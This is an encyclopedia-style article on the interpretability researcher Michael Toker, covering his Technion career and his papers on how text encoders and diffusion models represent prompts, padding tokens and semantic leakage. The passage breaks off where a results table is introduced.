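# Michael Toker: career and research on the inner workings of image generators and language models

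## Career, collaborators and the models he studies

Michael Toker is a computer scientist who works on interpretability, which examines a neural network's internal states to learn how it computes its output. He did his doctoral research under Yonatan Belinkov at the Technion in Haifa, Israel. Most of his papers concern text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written prompts. He is also the second author of a paper on what large language models, the systems behind chatbots, encode about their own errors.

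### Education and posts

According to Toker's CV, he studied for a BSc in computer science at the Technion from October 2017 to March 2022. In February 2021, he took a student post in computer vision at Rafael, an Israeli defence company. He stayed on as an algorithm developer from October 2021 to October 2022, working on deep-learning methods and a tracking algorithm.

In October 2022 Toker entered the Technion's direct doctoral track. His thesis is on explainability in language models, and he is expected to graduate in 2027. His adviser, Belinkov, completed a PhD at MIT in 2018 and did postdoctoral research at Harvard. The Israel Young Academy lists Belinkov's main interests as interpreting the internal mechanisms of AI models, assessing their robustness and safety, and making them easier to control. Toker also taught introductory computer science in Python, founded the Technion's Google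 Developer Student Club and helped run a hackathon for community projects.

Toker seems to have earned a master's degree during his direct doctorate, a track that normally skips the separate master's. The Azrieli Foundation, whose graduate fellowship he holds, lists both a BSc and an MSc in its profile *Michael Toker*. In its notice *Diffusion Lens* (2024), the Technion announced his MSc thesis seminar for 29 January 2024, fifteen months into the doctoral track.

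He also interned in Nvidia's AI group in Tel Aviv under Gal Chechik, who leads the company's research lab there. The date of the internship is uncertain. On his homepage, Toker describes it as completed in "summer 2026", but that line was already there on 17 March 2026, so the year must be wrong. Summer 2025 would fit the wording, though nothing else confirms it. Chechik and Toker had co-written a paper by January 2025.

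The Technion's notice *Interpretability in Multimodal Models* (2026) announced Toker's PhD thesis seminar for 2 September 2026.

### Papers and collaborators

Belinkov is a co-author of six of the seven papers on Toker's homepage, and a few other co-authors recur. Hadas Orgad, also at the Technion, worked with him on three. *Diffusion Lens* (Toker, Orgad and colleagues, 2024) turned the intermediate states of a text encoder into pictures. *Padding Tone* (Toker, Galil and colleagues, 2025), which Orgad and Chechik co-authored, examined what the filler tokens in a prompt do. Orgad led *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024), for which they trained small classifiers to detect a language model's errors from its internal states.

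Mor Ventura co-authored *Diffusion Lens* and later led two papers with Toker. *NL-Eye* (Ventura, Toker and colleagues, 2024) is a test of visual reasoning. *DeLeaker* (Ventura, Toker and colleagues, 2026) presents a method against semantic leakage, the unintended transfer of features from one thing in a prompt to another. Roi Reichart, also of the Technion, worked on both and on the language-model paper. Guy Kaplan, of the Hebrew University, shared the lead with Toker on *Follow the Flow* (Kaplan, Toker and colleagues, 2025), a study of which tokens carry the meaning of a phrase.

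Toker and Belinkov had different collaborators on the remaining paper, *A Dataset for Metaphor Detection in Early Medieval Hebrew Poetry* (2024): Ophir Münz-Manor, a scholar of early Hebrew poetry, and the computer scientists Oren Mishali and Benny Kimelfeld. The group annotated a set of poems and released it for other researchers. dblp, a bibliography of computer science, also lists a 2023 conference paper with Münz-Manor as first author and Toker as second.

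| Year | Paper | Venue | Toker's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | *A Dataset for Metaphor Detection* | EACL | First of five |
| 2024 | *Diffusion Lens* | ACL | First of five |
| 2025 | *Padding Tone* | NAACL | First of seven |
| 2025 | *LLMs Know More Than They Show* | ICLR | Second of seven |
| 2025 | *NL-Eye* | ICLR | Second of six |
| 2026 | *DeLeaker* | ICLR | Second of five, equal contribution with Ventura |
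| 2026 | *Follow the Flow* | ACL | Second of five, equal contribution with Kaplan |

The years given are those of the conferences; some of the papers came out as preprints a year earlier. ACL, EACL and NAACL are conferences on computational linguistics, and ICLR is one on machine learning. For the two papers with equal contributions, Toker's homepage lists his name first, while the published versions start with Ventura and Kaplan.

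### Metaphors in Hebrew liturgical poetry

The Hebrew paper is about piyyut, Jewish liturgical poetry, much of which survived only in manuscripts from a medieval synagogue in Cairo. Scholars who study figurative language in these texts mark the metaphors by hand, and the aim was to have a program do part of that work. It is the only one of the papers that deals with neither pictures nor a model's internal states.

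The dataset holds 309 poems with 73,179 words. Of these, 172 date from the fifth century and are nearly all anonymous; the other 137 are by Pinchas Ha-Cohen, who lived in Tiberias in the eighth century. A professor of Hebrew literature marked every metaphor. Metaphors made up 16.3% of the words in the older group and 21.3% in Pinchas's poems. A second expert independently annotated part of each group. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.618 and 0.628 for the two groups. Specialists often differ about what counts as a metaphor, so any program's score is uncertain too.

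Toker and colleagues compared two Hebrew language models on the task. AlephBERT was trained on 1.9 billion words of modern Hebrew, and BEREL on only 220 million words of rabbinic Hebrew, which is closer to the poems. They fine-tuned both by continuing their training on the annotated poems, then scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged words that are metaphors) with recall (the share of metaphors that the model flags). BEREL scored higher despite its smaller training set, with 43.7 and 46.5 out of 100 on the two groups against AlephBERT's 40.8 and 42.2. Penalising missed metaphors more heavily in training raised BEREL's scores to 48.7 and 49.4, the best in the paper, but somewhat lowered its precision.

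A simple rule that gives each word its most frequent label from the training poems scores about 24, so the models learned much more than a word list. BEREL scored 54.6 on words that appeared in its training poems and still reached 44.3 on words that did not. At this level, BEREL is useful for suggesting passages to a scholar but far from able to replace one.

### Inferring causes and outcomes from pictures

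NL-Eye is also a dataset, for vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in words. It tests abductive reasoning, the step from an observation to its most plausible cause or consequence. Each item has a premise picture and two hypothesis pictures, and the model must choose the more likely hypothesis and explain its choice. In one item, the premise shows a man with a broken leg, and the hypotheses show a wet floor with and without a warning sign. The floor without the sign better explains his injury.

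There are 350 such triplets, or 1,050 pictures. Twenty people wrote the scenes. Two of the researchers then generated the pictures, mostly with Midjourney and DALL-E 3, and reworked them until the people and settings matched within each triplet. Without this matching, a model could pick the hypothesis whose style looked more like the premise.

Ventura and colleagues also noticed that models favoured a hypothesis because of its position, so they showed every triplet twice, with the hypotheses swapped, and gave credit only if the model answered correctly both times. Random guessing then scores 25%. An arbitrary rule that compares the brightness of the top-left pixels scores 50%, because it picks the same picture in either order.

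People scored 85%. The best model score was 60%, from GPT-4o when it saw the three pictures joined into one. It scored only 16% when it saw them separately, because it nearly always chose the first hypothesis. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 51% on separate pictures, and every other result was below 50%. With 350 items, the sampling error is around five points, so Gemini's score does not differ meaningfully from the pixel rule's. Even when models chose correctly, human judges accepted at most half of their explanations, compared with 95% of the explanations people wrote.

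To find out where the models went wrong, the researchers replaced the pictures with the written descriptions they were based on. GPT-4o then scored 80% and Claude 3 Opus 81%. When models wrote their own captions and GPT-4o reasoned from those, scores ranged from 29% to 40%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the errors come more from perception than from reasoning. The comparison supports this only in part, because the original descriptions are short sentences that people wrote to set up the contrast. Those people had already picked out the decisive detail from the rest of the scene, which may be a large part of the reasoning.

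These scores are for 2024 models. *VRIQ* (2026), which uses a different set of visual puzzles, reports that GPT-4o scored 30.3%, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, at high reasoning effort, scored 70.9% on abstract puzzles and 67.0% on puzzles with natural images. People still did better than every model tested. The puzzles do not test reasoning about likely causes, so the results give only a rough idea of how far a current model would close the gap on NL-Eye.

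### Stated aims and funding

Toker writes on his homepage that he aims to understand how image generators, language models and vision-language models encode information and carry out their calculations. The summary for his thesis seminar also covers using the findings to fix specific faults, such as semantic leakage. The Azrieli Foundation writes that he also seeks to "mitigate unsafe behaviours", meaning biased, misleading or harmful responses.

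Several of the papers acknowledge funding for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. *Diffusion Lens* and *Padding Tone* both list an AI Alignment grant from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, along with support from the Israel Science Foundation and an Azrieli fellowship for early-career faculty. *Follow the Flow* acknowledges Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's name since late 2025, and lists the Azrieli Graduate Studies Fellowship as Toker's own support. The alignment grant supported the research as a whole, and the acknowledgements do not link it to Toker personally.

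### From a prompt to a picture

After a conference talk, Belinkov summed up his group's work on image generators with the question "Why do we ask for a penguin and get a cat?" (Technion, 2025). Answering it requires following a prompt through the two main parts of a text-to-image model. The text encoder is a language model that turns the prompt into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The diffusion model then makes the picture, guided by those vectors.

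Given the prompt "a pelican in a box", the text encoder first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word such as "box" is usually a single token, but one widely used encoder splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an". The system then adds padding tokens to bring every prompt to the same length. Each token starts as a fixed vector, so the starting vector for "box" is the same whether the prompt is about pelicans or boxing.

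The vectors next pass through a stack of layers, around two dozen in the encoders that *Diffusion Lens* examines. Each layer takes in all the vectors and produces a new one for each token, which is the token's internal representation at that layer. After a few layers, the representation of "lic" can reflect the tokens on either side of it as well as its own three letters.

Attention lets one token draw information from others. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It compares the query of "lic" with the key of every token that "lic" can attend to, and gives better matches larger weights. It then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. The weights are softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where Q and K hold the queries and keys, d is the length of a key, and softmax rescales each token's weights so that they add up to one.

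The encoder determines which tokens can affect how "lic" is encoded. In T5, which was trained on text, attention runs in both directions, so "box", which comes later, can affect "lic". In CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, attention covers only the token itself and the tokens before it. Toker's papers cover both kinds of encoder. Stable Diffusion 2 uses CLIP, DeepFloyd uses T5, and FLUX, a newer image generator, uses both.

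The last layer's vectors go to the diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. This model also uses attention, here between patches of the image and tokens of the prompt. Each patch produces a query and the tokens supply keys and values, so the patch where a bird is forming can draw on the tokens of "pelican".

In Stable Diffusion 2 and Stable Diffusion XL, information flows only from the text to the image, so the text vectors stay as the encoder produced them while the image patches change at each step. In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, image patches and text tokens attend to each other, so the representation of a word such as "pelican" also changes as the image forms.

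A user types a prompt and gets a picture without seeing the vectors the model computes in between. To read or replace those vectors, a researcher needs the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Toker's experiments therefore rely mainly on models whose developers have released the weights, including versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in his language-model work.

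## Tracing a prompt through layers and padding tokens

Normally, the diffusion model receives only the vectors from the text encoder's last layer. *Diffusion Lens* feeds it the vectors from an earlier layer instead, so the picture shows what the diffusion model generates from a partly encoded prompt. *Padding Tone* uses the last layer's vectors but replaces those of some tokens to find out which tokens the picture depends on. Neither method requires extra training.

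### Pictures from earlier layers

Let hˡ be the output of layer l, with one vector for every token, padding included. In ordinary use, an encoder with L layers leads to the picture

I = Diff(ln_f(hᴸ)),

where ln_f is the encoder's final layer norm and Diff is the whole denoising process. Diffusion Lens skips the layers after l:

I = Diff(ln_f(hˡ)).

Repeating this for several values of l gives a series of pictures for one prompt.

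A layer norm rescales each vector to a standard size and then multiplies each of its numbers by a learned factor. The diffusion model was trained only on vectors that had gone through this step, and when Toker and colleagues left it out, the pictures were meaningless. They could have trained a converter for each layer instead of using the layer norm, but a converter might add information that the layer lacks.

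Diffusion Lens is based on the logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist published in 2020. The last step of a language model turns a vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies that step to an earlier layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. Diffusion Lens replaces this last step with the diffusion model, because a list of likely words conveys little about an animal's shape or a person's face.

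*Lenses* (Goswami and Bompilwar, 2024) summarises the known faults of the logit lens. The logit lens works badly on some language models and is biased towards certain words at early layers, which may also hold information in a different form from the one the last step uses. A later method, the tuned lens, trains a small correction for each layer. Diffusion Lens makes no correction beyond the layer norm, so a mismatch between layers can distort its pictures too.

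Toker and colleagues tested the CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the T5 encoder of DeepFloyd. They generated pictures from every fourth layer, which gave six or seven per prompt, and repeated each with four random seeds, which set the starting noise. Ten paid annotators and GPT-4V answered about 66,560 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contained a dog. GPT-4V answered 37% of them. Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.87 for common animals but only 0.48 for whether one object of a pair was present, perhaps because early layers often blend the two.

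### The order in which things appear

The main results cover only prompts for which every picture from the last layer was correct. Among these, simpler prompts needed fewer layers. In DeepFloyd, single objects emerged between layers 4 and 16, objects with a colour between 16 and 20, and pairs of coloured objects between 20 and 24. "A cow" was complete by layer 8, while "a pink snail and an orange donut" was not right until layer 24.

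Early layers often produced images with the right objects in the wrong relation. For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 produced an image of a cake decorated with a cloud, and layer 20 showed clouds as frosting. Only the last layer produced a cake on a cloud. Toker and colleagues describe the early representations as a "bag of concepts".

They also tested which of two nouns appears at an earlier layer. They used a parser to analyze the grammar of captions written by people, then sampled 40 captions in which the second noun depends on the first, as in "a cat on a table", and 40 with the opposite pattern, as in "a kitchen table". In the table below, the main noun is the one the other depends on. In the remaining cases, both nouns appeared at the same layer.

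| Encoder | Position of the main noun | First noun appeared earlier | Second noun appeared earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | First | 50.8% | 33.9% |
| T5 | Second | 35.5% | 51.6% |
| CLIP | First | 58.4% | 23.8% |
| CLIP | Second | 54.9% | 27.9% |

T5 tends to follow the grammar, while CLIP tends to follow the word order. With 40 captions per group, T5's gaps of 16 to 17 points are less certain than CLIP's gaps of 27 to 35 points. Toker and colleagues suggest that the encoders may differ because they were trained with different objectives. Another possible explanation is that tokens in CLIP can't attend to later tokens, so the first noun's representation never depends on the second.

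Common animals such as the kangaroo appeared as early as layer 8, while rare ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, mostly appeared only in the top layers. The researchers sorted the animals by daily views of their Wikipedia pages and confirmed that the common names were also more frequent in a large set of training captions. For rare animals, DeepFloyd first produced an animal, then one of the right general type, then the right species. For celebrities, it produced a person first and a recognisable face only in the final layers.

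### When the final picture is wrong

For "a green cat and a blue rocket", the last layer gave a picture with the wrong colours. Earlier layers had produced the green cat and the blue rocket separately, so the encoder failed at combining them. For "a black bird and a green bear", however, the bear was black at every layer. The phrase "black bear" is probably common in the training data, and the word "black" elsewhere in the prompt may have been enough to produce a black bear.

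In most categories, 10% to 25% of prompts failed. When the prompt had one coloured object or a relation such as "in" or "on", an earlier layer had produced a correct picture in about 80% of the failures. The share was lower for pairs of coloured objects, and there were very few such cases for rare animals and celebrities. The 80% probably overstates how much the last layers lose, because each failed prompt had five or six earlier pictures, any of which could count as a success, and the annotators were told to lean towards "yes".

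Toker and colleagues examined the colour pairs that failed in at least three of four attempts. In 40% of these cases in DeepFloyd and 70% in Stable Diffusion, at least one object did not appear correctly at any earlier layer, as with the green bear. In the rest, both objects had the right colour at some point.

If early layers hold details that the last layer loses, restoring those details should help the images match the prompt. Won, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment*, using prompts that contradict a familiar appearance, such as "Glass Saturn". They took the first layer's output, applied the final layer norm as in Diffusion Lens, and added a scaled copy of the result to the usual vectors during the early denoising steps. They scored each picture by how likely a second model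 was to answer "yes" when asked whether the picture showed the prompt.

Stable Diffusion 3's score rose from 0.525 to 0.716 in the best category, but only from 0.866 to 0.871 on a set of more ordinary prompts. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, one of the two models that Toker and colleagues studied, no category gained more than 0.06. The first layer therefore holds usable detail, but adding it back helps mainly when the prompt is unusual, and much more in Stable Diffusion 3 than in Stable Diffusion 2.1.

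Other researchers use the intermediate layers to guide image generation. According to *GRAN-TED* (2025), recent studies found that normalising and averaging the outputs of all the encoder's layers guides the image better than using any single layer.

### Gradual or localised knowledge

Toker and colleagues conclude that the encoder retrieves knowledge gradually, over many layers. They contrast this with research that places facts in specific layers, citing three papers. Belinkov co-wrote two of them: *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng and colleagues, 2022) and *ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023), which changes what an image generator depicts by editing its text encoder.

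Both views could be right, because the methods measure different things. An edit shows that changing one layer changes the output. Diffusion Lens shows at which layer the diffusion model can use what the encoder has computed. A single layer could supply a fact that the diffusion model can draw only after several more layers of processing. The gradual account also fits T5 better than CLIP, where the first meaningful picture of an animal already looked much like the last.

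A more serious problem is that the diffusion model was never trained on vectors from intermediate layers. A correct picture is still good evidence that a layer encodes a concept, because the diffusion model gets no other information about the prompt. If it draws a tarsier, the vectors must already distinguish tarsiers from other animals, although details such as the fur may come from the diffusion model's training. A wrong picture is much weaker evidence that the concept is missing, because the vectors may encode it in a form the diffusion model cannot use.

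A result from information theory, which Won and colleagues apply to text encoders, makes this sharper. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output alone, so

MI(prompt; hˡ) ≥ MI(prompt; hᴸ),

where MI is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Later layers cannot add information about what the user typed. They can add what the encoder learned in training about dik-diks, and they can change the form of the vectors. When a dik-dik appears only at layer 20, the picture does not reveal which of these happened. Common animals may also appear early partly because the diffusion model had more practice with them and can draw them from cruder vectors.

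Some generators cannot use earlier layers. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, fed the image generator Qwen-Image with vectors from different layers of its encoder, a vision-language model. Only vectors from the final layer, the one used in training, worked. The video generator HunyuanVideo-1.5 uses the third layer from the end by default. A picture can therefore fail because the developers trained the generator on a different layer.

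Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Vision Transformers*, found another limit when they applied Diffusion Lens to an image encoder. The pictures began to resemble the input at around layer 30 of 48. The method was unreliable for individual attention heads, the parallel attention units within a layer, because how closely a head's picture resembled the input was a poor predictor of how much removing that head changed the output. Their own version amplifies one head's output and blocks its indirect effects through later layers, and its pictures predicted the effect of removal better. They warn that a diffusion model can add its own artefacts.

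The limits Toker and colleagues list are more practical. Few image generators have public weights, most of the prompts came from templates, and large-scale conclusions require annotated pictures.

### Replacing words or padding

Bompilwar also objected that *Diffusion Lens* does not explain how the diffusion model turns the encoded prompt into a picture. *Padding Tone* addresses part of that question by studying padding tokens, which seem least likely to matter. FLUX extends every prompt to 512 tokens by default, so a short prompt becomes mostly padding. Language models usually mask padding so that it has no effect, but image generators generally process it like any other token.

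To test whether padding carries meaning, Toker, Galil and colleagues encode two inputs: the padded prompt, and a sequence that consists only of padding. The vectors from the second input are "clean pads", since no prompt has influenced them. The researchers then build two mixtures:

- **Words only:** the prompt's word vectors, followed by clean pads.
- **Padding only:** clean pads in place of the words, followed by the prompt's own padding vectors.

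If the padding-only mixture for "a pelican in a box" still produces a pelican, the padding must have picked up meaning from the words. This test is a form of patching, which means replacing chosen internal representations to see how the output changes. Clean pads work better for this than zeros would because they keep the length and typical values of a real encoder output. Kaplan and colleagues later reused clean pads to study single words.

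The study tested six models on 500 prompts. The researchers used GPT-4o to write the prompts in the style of an existing benchmark, to avoid prompts the models had seen in training, and checked them by hand. With ten seeds per prompt, each test of a model produced 5,000 pictures.

The study uses two measures to evaluate the pictures. The CLIP score is the similarity between CLIP's vector for a picture and its vector for the prompt. Pictures from complete prompts scored about 0.33. Kernel Inception Distance (KID) compares two sets of pictures by the features that an image-recognition network extracts from them. Here, the two sets are the pictures made from a mixture and those made from the complete prompt, and a lower KID means they differ less.

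| Model | Text encoder | KID, words only | KID, padding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Frozen | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| FLUX | Frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| LDM | Trained | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | Trained | 7.37 | 0.48 |

The paper gives no KID for the sixth model, Stable Diffusion XL, which has a frozen encoder, meaning that the encoder's weights stay fixed while the diffusion model trains. In models with frozen encoders, the words alone gave almost the same pictures as the complete prompt, so the encoder had put little or nothing useful into the padding. In LDM and LLaMA-UNet, the encoder was also trained on image generation and could learn to use the padding tokens. LLaMA-UNet relied on them so much that the padding alone produced pictures closer to the originals than the words alone did.

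The padding tokens closest to the prompt carried most of the meaning. In LLaMA-UNet, the first fifth of the padding alone reached a CLIP score of 0.30, the second fifth 0.23 and the third 0.17. The two trained models use different encoders from the others, so the comparison in the table cannot isolate the effect of training. A second test helps isolate it. LLaMA-UNet's image training is stored in a removable set of weight changes, and when the researchers scaled these down, fewer padding tokens carried information.

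### Padding inside the diffusion model

Padding that is empty when it leaves the encoder can still fill up later, depending on the type of attention. Stable Diffusion 2 and XL use cross-attention, which leaves the text vectors unchanged, so empty padding stays empty. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use joint attention over text and image, with weights

softmax([Q_text, Q_image][K_text, K_image]ᵀ/√d).

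Here a padding token has its own query, so it can collect information from the words and the image, and image patches can use that information in later layers. Researchers call tokens that work this way registers.

To test for this, Toker, Galil and colleagues ran the complete prompt and the all-padding prompt through the diffusion model side by side. Before every attention block, at every denoising step, they replaced either the words or the padding with the matching clean pads. They report these scores for FLUX:

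| Tokens kept | CLIP score against the prompt | Similarity to the original picture |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Padding only | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Clean pads only | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The padding tokens had clearly gained some information about the picture, but images made from the word tokens alone matched the prompt just as well as images made from all the tokens. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", padding alone produced a cosy picture that did not fit the prompt well. Toker, Galil and colleagues suggest that padding in FLUX holds visual detail while the meaning stays mainly in the words.

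Padding has almost no effect in two of the six models, Stable Diffusion 2 and XL. It carries meaning from the encoder in LDM and LLaMA-UNet, and takes up information during diffusion in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. The researchers note that other architectures and prompts may behave differently, and that the CLIP score and KID miss some aspects of image quality.

### Later findings on padding

The first outcome depends on what counts as padding. CLIP marks the end of each prompt with a special token, which *Padding Tone* treats separately because it holds most of the meaning. In Stable Diffusion 2, this end token alone scored 0.31, compared with 0.33 for the complete prompt. In *STEDiff*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a CLIP-based version of Stable Diffusion that uses copies of the end token as padding. One copy was enough to produce a picture with similar content, though later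 copies became less like the first, especially for complex prompts.

A frozen encoder's padding can also carry information about the prompt. In *ASemConsist*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) examined the three encoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and found that OpenCLIP keeps much of the prompt's meaning in its padding, while the padding from CLIP and T5 is mostly unrelated to the prompt. To keep a character consistent across pictures, they wrote each scene's description into the OpenCLIP padding.

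Evidence for registers has grown, and in newer generators they may do more than *Padding Tone* found. Qwen-Image wraps each prompt in a fixed chat template, which leaves five template tokens after the user's words. In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced these tokens at the encoder's output with an average over 100 other prompts, and most pictures hardly changed. They then blocked attention inside the diffusion model, in a simplified setting with a single denoising step. An apple remained when the template tokens could not attend to the prompt, but disappeared within the first two blocks when they could not attend to the image. The template tokens had taken the object's identity from the image, where the first block had already put it.

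However, a token that attracts much attention is not necessarily essential. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) removed the most-attended token for each attention head in one layer of Stable Diffusion 3, at every denoising step. Over 553 prompts, the average CLIP score changed by only 0.0005, but removing these tokens changed the look of the pictures about six times as much as masking random tokens did. Wu and Summa did not determine whether the removed tokens were padding. If many were, the result would fit the division of labour that Toker, Galil and colleagues suggest for FLUX. The result does not contradict the Qwen-Image finding, because removing one token per head leaves others that could carry the same information.

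## Finding and correcting mix-ups between objects in images

Given the prompt "a pool by a table", FLUX can draw a pool table instead of a swimming pool. Given "a cow and a horse in a farm", an image generator may put a cow's ears on the horse. Both are examples of semantic leakage, but they can start in different parts of the model. In the pool example, the text encoder encodes "pool" as a pool table before the diffusion model begins. In the farm example, the encoder may represent both animals correctly, and their features mix while the image forms. *Follow the Flow* examines the encoder, while *DeLeaker* intervenes during diffusion.

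The two papers also use the term "leakage" slightly differently. In *Follow the Flow*, it means that the context changes a word's meaning even though the prompt is unambiguous. In *DeLeaker*, it means that features pass between similar things, which is more likely for a cow and a horse than for a cow and a parrot. Ventura and colleagues distinguish this from faulty attribute binding, where the model puts an attribute from the prompt on the wrong object, such as a blue frog for "a red frog and a blue rabbit". In the cow and horse example, by contrast, the prompt does not mention ears.

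### Which tokens carry a word's meaning

To find out what one token conveys, Kaplan and colleagues encode the whole prompt, keep that token's vector and replace all the others with clean pads. The diffusion model generates an image from the result. The vision-language model Qwen2-VL then checks whether the image shows the item the token belongs to. An item is a word or a fixed expression with a single meaning, such as "hot air balloon".

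T5 splits "pelican" into the tokens "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produces a pelican by itself. Kaplan and colleagues call "lic" a representative token and the other two non-representative, or redundant.

They applied the test to 3,891 nouns, names and adjectives from 1,053 benchmark prompts, mainly in FLUX-schnell, a fast version of FLUX. For 89% of these items, at least one token could produce the item by itself, and usually only one or two could. For "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", "Gate" alone produced the bridge. In items with several tokens, 52% of the tokens were redundant.

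When no single token produced a picture of the item, using all of its tokens usually failed too. To find out which part of the model was at fault, the researchers used T5's decoder to turn the encoded item into a written description. The description was accurate in 67% of these cases. For "tuba", it described a musical instrument played by blowing into a mouthpiece. When the description was accurate, the encoder had captured the concept, and the diffusion model probably failed to draw it.

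Removing the redundant tokens slightly improved the pictures, raising the share of correct results on 339 prompts from 83.48% to 87.02%. The paper reports this as a 21% improvement, which is the relative fall in failures, from about 56 to 44. Around 14 prompts went from wrong to right and only two or three from right to wrong, so the gain is unlikely to be chance. However, Qwen2-VL both determined which tokens to keep and judged the final pictures, which may favour the method.

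Testing every token this way requires many extra pictures, so Kaplan and colleagues trained a single-layer linear classifier to identify redundant tokens from their vectors. It reached 83% accuracy, 90% precision, 86% recall and an F1 score of 88%. The 90% precision means that about one in ten of the tokens it marks as redundant is actually representative. The 21% figure comes from labels based on pictures, so it does not show how much using the classifier would improve the pictures.

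### Words that change each other's meaning

The same method can detect whether one item influences another. For "tree reflection in the lake", Kaplan and colleagues generate one picture from "reflection" as encoded in the full prompt and another from "reflection" encoded alone. If a lake appears only in the first, information has passed from "lake" to "reflection".

They found such influence in 1,699 of 15,950 pairs, or 10.65%. It came from earlier and later words about equally often, which T5's two-way attention allows. Much of it is harmless or necessary, as when "old" affects "man". The rate is approximate because Qwen2-VL's answers matched human judgement in only 81% of the cases checked for this test, compared with 93% for single items.

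Influence becomes leakage when it gives a word the wrong meaning, typically a word with several meanings. For example, the model draws baseball bats for "bats fly around a baseball stadium" and a zebra crossing for "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station". The researchers collected 110 such prompts, starting from a set that Royi Rassin and colleagues published in 2022 and adding new ones with GPT-4o. They kept only prompts that were clear to human annotators but that the model got wrong.

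In 93% of these cases, the encoder had already given the word the wrong meaning, but it preserved the right one when it encoded the word alone. This is strong evidence that the encoder causes this kind of error. The 93% figure does not extend to all errors, since the prompts were specifically about misread words.

The repair replaces the misread word's vectors with clean ones. For the zebra, the researchers encode "standing zebra" separately and insert the result into the encoded prompt, keeping "standing" because the picture needs that detail. The repair reduced leakage from 94% of the prompts to 14% in FLUX-schnell, and from 79% to 20% in FLUX-dev, a slower version. RAG-Diffusion, a method that confines each object to its own region of the picture, lowered it only to 43% and 39%.

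To use the repair, a user must first identify the misread word and decide which neighbouring words to encode with it. The technique also lets the user choose a meaning when the prompt is truly ambiguous. In a test with words such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine, 95% of the pictures matched the chosen meaning.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested Nano-Banana, a Google model whose internal vectors are not public. They changed the misleading context, for example from a baseball stadium to a football stadium, and counted leakage when only the changed prompt gave the right meaning. The rate was 26%, which isn't directly comparable with the rates for FLUX because this test excludes prompts that fail in both versions.

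### Differences between encoders

The position of the representative token depends on the encoder. In T5, it can be anywhere in the item. In CLIP and in Gemma, a language model that the image generator SANA uses as its encoder, it is usually the item's last token, because only that token can use information from the whole item. This makes redundant tokens easier to find in CLIP and Gemma.

Influence between items was more common in SANA, where it occurred in 17.45% of pairs, than in FLUX, and only earlier items influenced later ones. In "a black baseball hat with a flame decal on it", for example, "black baseball" affected "hat", but not vice versa.

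The method works less well with CLIP. In SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, 55% of items had no representative token, compared with 11% in FLUX. CLIP stores much of the prompt's meaning in its end token, which the method replaces when it tests a word. Pictures made from the end token alone matched the prompt in 62% of cases, compared with 73% for the complete prompt. If a picture made from a CLIP token doesn't show the item, that is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot represent it.

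It is still unclear why T5 puts the meaning in one token rather than another. Tokens spelled more like the full item are somewhat more likely to be representative, but there are exceptions, such as the "T" in "T-shirt".

### Separating objects during diffusion

DeLeaker changes the attention scores inside the diffusion model while it generates an image. It requires no training or user-provided layout. For a prompt about a cow and a horse, it first locates each animal. It measures how strongly each image patch attends to the word "horse" and assigns a patch to the horse if its score is more than 0.9 standard deviations above the average. It combines these scores over several early layers and steps, then fills small holes and removes isolated patches. Early attention works best because the two regions are often clear in the first of the 20 denoising steps but start to blend later.

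In the second step, DeLeaker suppresses attention between the animals. It blocks the horse's patches from attending to the word "cow", and the cow's patches from attending to "horse". Between the two groups of patches, it blocks only links whose strength is more than two standard deviations above the average.

Finally, DeLeaker strengthens each animal's link to its own name. It multiplies the scores between the horse's patches and "horse" by 1.2, and does the same for the cow. A factor of 2 produced visible artefacts. DeLeaker makes both kinds of change from the second denoising step to the thirteenth.

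The formula in the first preprint reverses the word links. As written, it would block each animal's link to its own name and strengthen its link to the other animal's name. The paper's text and the project page of Ventura and colleagues both describe the procedure given here.

### A dataset of images with leakage

To test the method, Ventura and colleagues built SLIM, a set of 1,130 images from FLUX-dev in which people had confirmed leakage. About 840 come from prompts with two similar animals, and the rest from prompts with three animals or three kinds of fruit and vegetables. Some prompts add an interaction, such as a raccoon hugging an opossum, or an artistic style. Another set contains about 370 images from SANA.

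The automatic judge is a vision-language model that compares the original image with the corrected one. It first lists the visual differences between the two animals, using its general knowledge and reference pictures. It then describes how typical each animal looks in each image, and decides which image is better and whether the difference is major or minor. The researchers randomised the order of the images to offset position bias.

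They compared DeLeaker with several alternatives. RAG-Diffusion, RPF and 3DIS use a layout that specifies where each object goes. QwenFLUX receives the faulty image with an instruction to correct it. The other two change only the prompt. One asks for each animal to keep its own features, and the other adds a language model's description of each animal. The table shows the results for the 840 images of pairs. LPIPS measures how much the new image differs visually from the original, and lower values mean smaller changes.

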